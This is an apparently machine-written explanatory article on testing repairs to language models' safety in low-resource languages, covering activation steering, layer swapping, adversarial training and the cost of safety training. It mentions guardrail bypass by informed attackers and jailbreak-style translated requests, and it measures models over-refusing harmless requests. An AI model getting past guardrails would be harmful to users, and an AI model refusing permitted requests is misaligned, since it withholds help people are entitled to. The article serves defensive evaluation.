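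The core should stay private for as long as possible, while the tester can publish each fresh part after using it. Reusing the core also saves annotators' time, since they only need to check the new texts. The same arrangement suits harmful-request tests, where speakers could write new requests each year about recent scams or rumours.

### What a test of a repair should include

A repair is any change meant to make a model more robust, such as further training or an adjustment to its activations. Rerunning the benchmark that exposed the problem is not enough to show that a repair worked, because the model may have improved only on those items.

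| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Items kept out of the repair | The model has only learned the examples used to repair it |
| A fresh attack on the repaired model | The repair has blocked the old attack but left or created other weaknesses |
| Harmless requests | The model now refuses more of everything |
| General ability | The model has become worse at ordinary tasks |
| Languages not used in the repair | The repair doesn't transfer, or has made another language worse |

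Testing a repair requires a fresh attack, which is easy to forget. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers who know how a defence works can get past most existing guardrails. The adversarial texts that exposed the original weakness can't test for this, because their makers didn't know about the repair.

Held-out items are scarce in a low-resource language. If a tester has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and uses 32 of each for a repair, only 68 of each remain for the test. Requests from the same scenario should all go to either the repair or the test, because otherwise the test will contain near-copies of the examples used in the repair.

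### Recalibrating the refusal signal

Aziz and colleagues based their repair on their diagnosis that models often detect harm in low-resource languages but don't act on it. They compute a harmfulness direction in each of ten high-resource languages and use those directions to reduce every request's activation to ten numbers. A simple classifier then learns to separate harmful from harmless requests from these numbers. To calibrate it for a language, they add 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in that language.

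When the classifier flags a request as harmful, the program adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. Otherwise it removes the direction. The amount added is

$$\lambda = Q_{0.75}(S_H) - Q_{0.25}(S_N)$$

where $S_H$ and $S_N$ are the harmfulness scores of harmful and harmless requests in the high-resource languages. It is the upper quartile of the first group minus the lower quartile of the second, so the tester doesn't have to tune it for each language. The model's weights stay the same, and generating an answer takes only 0.7% to 2.2% longer.

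They measure success by selectivity, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. The table gives averages over three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods that also adjust activations, and all three methods in the table used the same examples.

| Version | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
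| Unmodified | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues' repair | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The repair gained 20.5 points over the unmodified models. This comparison is more useful than its lead over the other two methods, since neither of them beat the unmodified models. AdaSteer did much better with its own training data, averaging 29.4, but still scored below the unmodified models.

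The results also differ by model. Qwen's selectivity rose from 15.3 to 42.4, Gemma's from 60.1 to 79.6 and Llama's from 26.6 to 41.5. When the repair used no examples in the target language, Qwen and Gemma still improved, but Llama's selectivity fell to 19.0. Someone who used that version on Llama and tested only in English would have made the model less safe without noticing.

An average selectivity score can hide a rise in refusals of harmless requests in one language. In Sinhala, Qwen's refusals of harmful requests rose from 41.4% to 74.7%, but its refusals of harmless ones more than doubled, from 11.6% to 25.6%. Selectivity still went up by 19 points because refusals of harmful requests rose by more percentage points.

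The repair does fairly well on held-out items. Aziz and colleagues kept the test requests separate, and also tried the repair on IndoSafety, a benchmark partly written by native speakers in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. However, adding the direction to every request, without a classifier, produced higher rates (71.5%, 92.7% and 62.4%). All these figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the repair stayed selective.

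The researchers calibrated the classifier in one low-resource language and tested it in another to see whether calibration transfers. The average F1 of Gemma's classifier fell only slightly, from 0.912 in the original language to 0.908 in the new one. Llama's fell from 0.804 to 0.628, so a tester can't assume that examples in Swahili will repair Llama in Khmer.

The check of general ability is the weakest. On the multiple-choice exam Global-MMLU, average scores changed by at most 0.6 points, and Aziz and colleagues conclude that the repair preserves the models' usefulness. But Qwen and Gemma had scored near chance before the repair, so their scores had little room to fall. A better check would have native speakers compare ordinary answers from before and after the repair. Aziz and colleagues also report no new attack on the repaired models, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee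 robustness to adversarial requests.

The remaining failures suggest what to try next. In Gemma, the classifier missed the harm in 94% of the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse, so better calibration could help. In Qwen, the classifier flagged 68% of its unrefused harmful requests, but the model answered them anyway. Those cases need a different repair, perhaps more training in writing refusals in the language.

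### Transferring layers from an English safety model

Developers often fine-tune a model on text in a low-resource language to improve its fluency, but this can weaken its safety training. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) tried to restore the model's safety by combining two fine-tuned copies of the same model. They trained one copy on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, and the other on about 2,000 English safety examples.

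A program then measures how much each kind of training changed each layer, relative to the layer's original size, and converts these changes into shares of the total. If safety training has a clearly larger share in a layer, the combined model uses that layer from the safety copy, and if language training does, it uses the layer from the language copy. If the shares are nearly equal, the program averages the two layers.

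Shin and Hwang tested the results on MultiJail, the set of translated harmful requests, to which they added their own Korean and Telugu translations. Each cell gives the average share of unsafe answers in the four languages, judged first by Gemma 3 and then by Qwen3Guard.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% / 32.6% | 41.4% / 22.2% |
| Trained on the language | 53.9% / 37.8% | 51.9% / 32.3% |
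| Trained on English safety examples | 24.2% / 16.0% | 41.3% / 21.6% |
| Trained on both together | 38.7% / 26.0% | 42.7% / 25.8% |
| Combined layers | 31.4% / 18.7% | 38.1% / 21.5% |

Combining layers clearly undid the damage from language training. Compared with the original models, it also made Llama considerably safer but Qwen3 only slightly safer. On Llama, the English safety copy alone was safer still. Its rate of unsafe answers was 3 to 7 points lower than the combined model's, though it scored about 1.5 to 2 points lower on three tests of general ability.

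The average also hides a failure in Swahili, where Qwen3's unsafe rate rose slightly after the transfer, from 72.9% to 74.3% with one judge and from 27.2% to 29.9% with the other. The judges' rates are so far apart that neither is reliable. When Shin and Hwang compared the judges with human labels on 50 requests per language, Qwen3Guard matched the labels every time in Korean but only 70% of the time in Swahili, where Gemma 3 matched them only 64% of the time. The annotators worked from Korean translations, which could have introduced further errors.

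Two of the other checks are also incomplete. The researchers chose the half-and-half averaging partly from results on MultiJail in Bengali, so those test items weren't fully held out. They also didn't test any harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse. The exam questions and maths problems they used to measure general ability seldom sound dangerous, so a model could do well on them and still refuse a harmless question about medicines.

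### Training classifiers on adversarial texts

Developers usually repair a text classifier through adversarial training, adding altered texts to the training data with their original labels. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on their five Bengali sentiment models. They trained one set of models with added paraphrases, another with texts translated into English and back, and a third with texts from all the attacks. They measured how often each attack still succeeded against the trained models.

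Training on all the attacks together lowered the success rate of every attack. This is good evidence that the repair works against known attacks. It doesn't show whether the repair works against unfamiliar ones, because every attack in the test had also supplied training texts. A stricter test would train on all but one of the attacks and test on the one left out, repeating this for each attack.

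A lower attack success rate doesn't always mean a better classifier. In this invented example, as in the Bengali study, the rate counts only answers that were correct before the attack.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 30% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 48% | 49% |

The attack's success rate falls by 10 points, but accuracy under attack hardly improves, and accuracy on ordinary texts falls by 10 points. In an extreme case, the classifier could give every text the same label. In one of the Bengali datasets, a collection of comments on cricket, about 73% of the texts are negative. A classifier that labeled everything negative would be right about 73% of the time, and no attack could change its output. A report on adversarial training therefore needs clean accuracy for each label as well as accuracy after a fresh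 attack.

Invalid texts do more harm in training than in a test. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one and the developer keeps the old label, the classifier learns a wrong answer. Ahmed and colleagues required each edited text to have a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, as measured by a multilingual embedding model, but an automatic limit like this can miss a reversed meaning. If there is little money for annotation, it makes sense to check a sample from each attack and leave out the attacks that produce many invalid texts.

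Choosing another model may also help. MuRIL, which covers many Indian languages, was much more robust than the models built specifically for Bengali. A developer could compare a few existing models before trying adversarial training.

### What safety training costs in different languages

Even a repair that passes all these checks may make some answers less useful. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, a study from August 2026, measured this loss by comparing four large open models with versions whose refusal direction had been removed from their weights. The researchers took 300 English requests that sound risky but are harmless, such as how to kill a computer process, and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini compared the helpfulness of each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time.

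The safety cost in a language $L$ is the rate at which the judge prefers the version without safety training:

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L)$$

A value of 50% means the two versions did equally well. The last column includes only pairs of answers with similar lengths, because a judge may favour longer answers.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other languages | Gap | Gap with similar lengths |
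|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 points | +8.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points | −5.9 points |

The study concludes that safety training consistently has a higher "cost" for speakers of other languages than for English speakers, but this clearly holds for only two of the four models. The term "cost" is also slightly misleading, because for Gemma and Qwen2.5 the judge preferred the safety-trained version on average in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English.

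The researchers' own results give little support to their explanation for Qwen3's reversed gap, which is that its safety mechanism fails to engage in other languages. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful requests in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages. The version without the refusal direction did so about 75% to 79% of the time in all six languages.

They also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether they received 20,000 English safety examples or 20,000 ordinary ones. The penalty was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. This is the most direct test of the cause, though it covers only one family of models. Which speakers are affected more seems to depend on the model and on how its developer trains it.

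The most useful finding for judging a repair is where the gap appeared. On ordinary harmless instructions, it shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2 in Gemma and disappeared in Qwen2.5. On two of the three sets of risky-sounding requests, refusals differed little, and most of the gap came from answers with less practical detail or narrower coverage, so counting only refusals would have missed most of it.

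This weakens but doesn't overturn the case for the repair by Aziz and colleagues. Their harmless requests are mostly ordinary instructions, and they counted only refusals. The selectivity of 54.5 is good evidence that the models refuse more of the right requests, but little evidence of how well they answer a harmless question about pesticides or painkillers. Shin and Hwang's transfer needs this check even more, since they didn't test whether models refuse harmless requests.

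The six-language study included none of the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, and native speakers checked the judge's preferences only in English, Korean and Chinese. The gap may therefore be much larger or smaller in Amharic or Khmer. To measure it, a tester could collect 100 harmless but risky-sounding questions in the language and show native speakers the answers from before and after the repair, without saying which is which. Asking the same questions in English would show whether the repair made answers worse in only one language.
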